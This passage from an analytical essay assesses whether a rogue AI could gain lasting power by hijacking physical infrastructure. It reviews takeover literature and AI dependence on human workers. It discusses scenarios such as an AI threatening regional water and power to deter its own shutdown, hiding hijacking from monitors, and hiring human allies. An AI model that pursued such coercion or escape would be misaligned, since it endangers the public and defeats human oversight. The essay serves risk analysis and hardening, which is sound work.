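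Diverting responders doesn't require a credible threat. It also still partly works once discovered, because a town without water needs help even if everyone knows the attack is a distraction. The effect is limited, though. If 100 pump stations each need a four-hour visit, that is 400 hours of work, or one day for 50 people. Most of those people would be water technicians, who wouldn't otherwise be searching for a rogue AI. The scarce responders are investigators at agencies such as the FBI and CISA. An AI might keep them busy for weeks with attacks in many states, but those attacks would also give them new evidence throughout that time.

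A rogue AI would probably care most about deterring its own shutdown. It might warn that water and power would fail across a region if anyone switched off the computers it ran on. This kind of coercion is easier than forcing people to change something, because they can comply by leaving things as they are. The threat may also be more believable than a nuclear one. Scholars who doubt that nuclear blackmail works argue that the threatener would lose too much by carrying out the threat, but an AI that expects to be switched off anyway has less to lose.

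This threat would be much weaker once discovered, because defenders could spend a few days moving vulnerable utilities to manual operation and then shut the AI down. American utilities coped with a milder version of this switch in July 2026 with very little notice. Stopping an AI that had just threatened a region's water supply would also easily justify a few days of boil-water notices.

The threat might also provoke the response it was meant to prevent, because it is designed to make people fear further attacks. In the RAND exercise, participants with this fear favoured more aggressive action, even if that action was itself disruptive. *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (Vermeer, 2025), by one of the exercise's designers, considers much more drastic measures, including a worldwide internet shutdown and an electromagnetic pulse high in the atmosphere. An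 internet shutdown would do enormous damage, but it would also cut the AI off from nearly every machine it had hijacked, though any programs it had already planted would keep running.

Deterrence could still work against an extreme measure like that, since governments would already have strong reasons to hesitate, but it would do much less to stop a crew from walking into one data centre. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025) says that shutting down AI confined to data centres is relatively straightforward, but that finding the hardware a rogue AI runs on could be very difficult or even impossible. An AI that nobody can find has little need to threaten a water supply, and threatening a few hundred small pumps would not be enough to protect one that has been found.

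### What writers on rogue AI say about physical power

*Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) observes that arguments about sudden AI takeover usually leave out the physical steps. Of the arguments that include them, few rely mainly on hijacked machines.

In *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* (Cold Takes, 2022), Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, argues that AI would not need to be smarter than people to defeat them. He estimates that whoever trained the first human-level AI could use the same computers to run several hundred million copies for a year. The copies would have no bodies, but they could earn money, recruit human allies and have those allies rent servers and buy land. They would build a headquarters with enough destructive potential that people would hesitate to attack it, as they hesitate to attack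 many small countries.

In Karnofsky's account, hijacking gives AIs a way to disrupt their opponents, but their lasting power comes from ownership and alliances. The AIs might operate robots remotely, or disable other people's equipment when they were ready to fight. They might also take over a company's servers and make it look as if they were still working for the company, much as Stuxnet replayed normal readings to the control room. But their headquarters stands on property that a human ally legally owns, so the owner has no reason to shut it down. The robots with hidden back doors also differ from hijacked ones, because the AIs help build them and have access from the first day.

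The research organisation METR described a narrower danger in its 2024 rogue replication threat model, in which AI agents copy themselves onto computers that they pay for or steal. These agents need chips and electricity, which data centre operators already provide, so the agents have no obvious use for hijacked machines such as water pumps.

*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) argues that a capable AI that hacked humanoid robots would gain immediate leverage in the physical world. The AI would then use the robots in a mass attack and rebuild infrastructure under its own control, a sequence the paper calls "straightforward". The immediate leverage is plausible, but the paper does not explain how the AI would keep the robots charged, repaired and out of their owners' hands. The evidence on hijacked machines suggests that the AI would struggle most with these tasks.

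In 2025 a three-person team at RAND, including Vermeer, studied whether AI could cause human extinction. Vermeer's summary, Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*, concludes that this would be immensely difficult but not impossible. An AI would need four things:

- the objective of causing extinction
- control of the key physical systems behind the threat, such as chemical plants
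- the ability to persuade people to help it and to hide what it was doing
- the ability to carry on without people

In this account, controlling chemical plants means running them on an industrial scale without monitors noticing. No hijacker in the table came close to doing that, even at Natanz.

The Existential Risk Observatory, a campaign group, replied in *Yes RAND, AI could really cause human extinction* (2025) that the RAND team had used the wrong threshold. It argued that an AI would not have to kill everyone to take control, and that once in control it could kill the rest without hurry. Its example is the Netherlands, a country of 9 million that surrendered in 1940 after the bombing of Rotterdam killed about 1,150 people, or about one in every 8,000 inhabitants.

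This is a fair criticism of a study limited to extinction, but Rotterdam is a poor model for hijacking. A German army was already in the Netherlands when the bombs fell, and it stayed for five years. The Dutch surrendered to an enemy that could bomb the next city and then occupy it. A hijacker who opened a floodgate could frighten people, but would have nobody to send in afterwards. The reply seems to account for this, since it suggests that an AI could steal from banks or cryptocurrency exchanges and hire people to do whatever it needed.

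By 2026 the debate had shifted to how long AI would continue to need people. That January, the AI researcher Ajeya Cotra proposed a milestone in her newsletter, Planned Obsolescence. She described a self-sufficient AI population that could keep making copies of itself if every human suddenly died. It would have to maintain its own power stations and buildings to keep running. To grow for long, it would also have to mine quartz, turn the quartz into silicon wafers and etch those into chips. Cotra thinks AI will more likely than not reach this milestone within ten years.

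In *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, a published debate with Cotra, the journalist Timothy B. Lee gives less than a 10% chance that AI will stop needing humans within 20 years, and says it may never happen. He expects robots to break down too often, and he doubts that AIs would have the unwritten knowledge that keeps chip plants running. He thinks that if everyone in the semiconductor industry vanished and left the machines and textbooks behind, the rest of humanity might need decades to restart production.

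Cotra guesses that today's AI systems depend on tens of millions of people. Lee doesn't dispute this, and the two disagree much more about the future. Hijacking every exposed controller would barely reduce that number, because most of the machines already run automatically and the people are there to repair and supply them.

This dependence would give an AI a reason to keep people alive, but doesn't guarantee that it would. Some sceptics still find this reassuring. *Why They Disagree* (2025) records one speaker's view that superintelligent AI will arrive before AI can sustain itself, so an AI that brought down civilisation would die out and leave some human survivors. *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry* (2026) models the relationship as a bargain in which an AI that doesn't care about people leaves them enough only while its dependence on them and what it would lose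 by fighting them are together large enough.

Hijacked machines might reduce a rogue AI's losses in a fight by letting it disable its opponents' equipment. They would make the AI less dependent on people only if they could replace human workers, which a pump controller cannot do.

### What would change the answer

Widespread general-purpose robots would most affect whether hijacked machines can give lasting power, because they could do the repairs and deliveries that a hijacker now needs people for. The number of robots would matter less than how long they lasted. Lee imagines a robot whose elbow motor wears out after a week. If an AI hijacked 10,000 of these, about 1,400 would fail every day. If one robot could replace two motors a day, about 700 robots, or 7% of the total, would have to work full time on repairs. The AI could sustain this while it had spare motors. Once they ran out, nearly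 every robot would stop within about a week.

The AI would therefore also need motor factories and their suppliers. *AI-kills-everyone scenarios require robotic infrastructure, but not necessarily nanotech* argues that the infrastructure for a takeover would have to grow to a size comparable to the world economy, and that hiding it could be difficult. Infrastructure made of hijacked machines would be even harder to hide, because the machines' owners would notice they were missing.

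Factories with few staff would weaken the argument in a different way. In a staffed control room, someone may notice a strange setting within minutes. At a plant visited once a week, a visible change could go unseen for three or four days on average, unless an alarm reached someone. The visitor might also no longer know how to run the plant by hand. The owner could still cut the power, and the factory would still need lorries to deliver materials and collect products. If the lorries and warehouses were also automated, an AI might keep a small production line going for a while before anyone asked about the missing goods.

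Cotra and Lee suggest some things to watch over the next two or three years:

- the number of humanoid robots, their cost and how easily owners can repair them
- whether robotic hands improve
- how many tasks in chip plants and power stations still need a person

Cotra most wants a count of the people AI depends on. If that number fell from tens of millions to a few thousand, an AI could perhaps get by with people it had coerced or won over. A few hijacked robots might then matter a lot, because they could do the work that remained. Lee doubts the number will fall that far. He thinks firms will automate 95 to 99% of a job and hire someone for the rest, and that these workers will be scattered across the world, including one at a particular mine in Chile.

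The larger change may come from owners legitimately giving AI systems control of their equipment. Karnofsky expects this to happen by default because it would be profitable. An AI that already ran a power station with its owner's permission would not need to break in, and its commands would look normal because running the station would be its job. The owner might also have let the manual controls decay and the staff who understood them leave. Sienicki and Sienicki think the important question is whether the owner could reverse such an arrangement in practice, whatever the contract allows.

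*The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* (2026) raises a similar concern with a model of AI populations that need people to restore them after failures. In the model, an AI population that depends entirely on people can't outlast them, but a sufficiently autonomous one can keep growing while humanity declines. Hijacking machines is a poor way to gain that autonomy because their owners want them back, while deliberate automation meets much less resistance.

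Owners can also make it less likely that an AI keeps control of hijacked machines. Participants in the RAND exercise wanted shutdown switches and manual backups built into connected machines, and a plan for finding and disabling compromised robots. *Hardening against AI takeover is difficult, but we should try* considers whether safeguards on infrastructure could stop even a superintelligent attacker. Better passwords and software may only delay such an attacker. A float switch or a hand-operated valve would keep working, although a robot next to the valve could still turn it.
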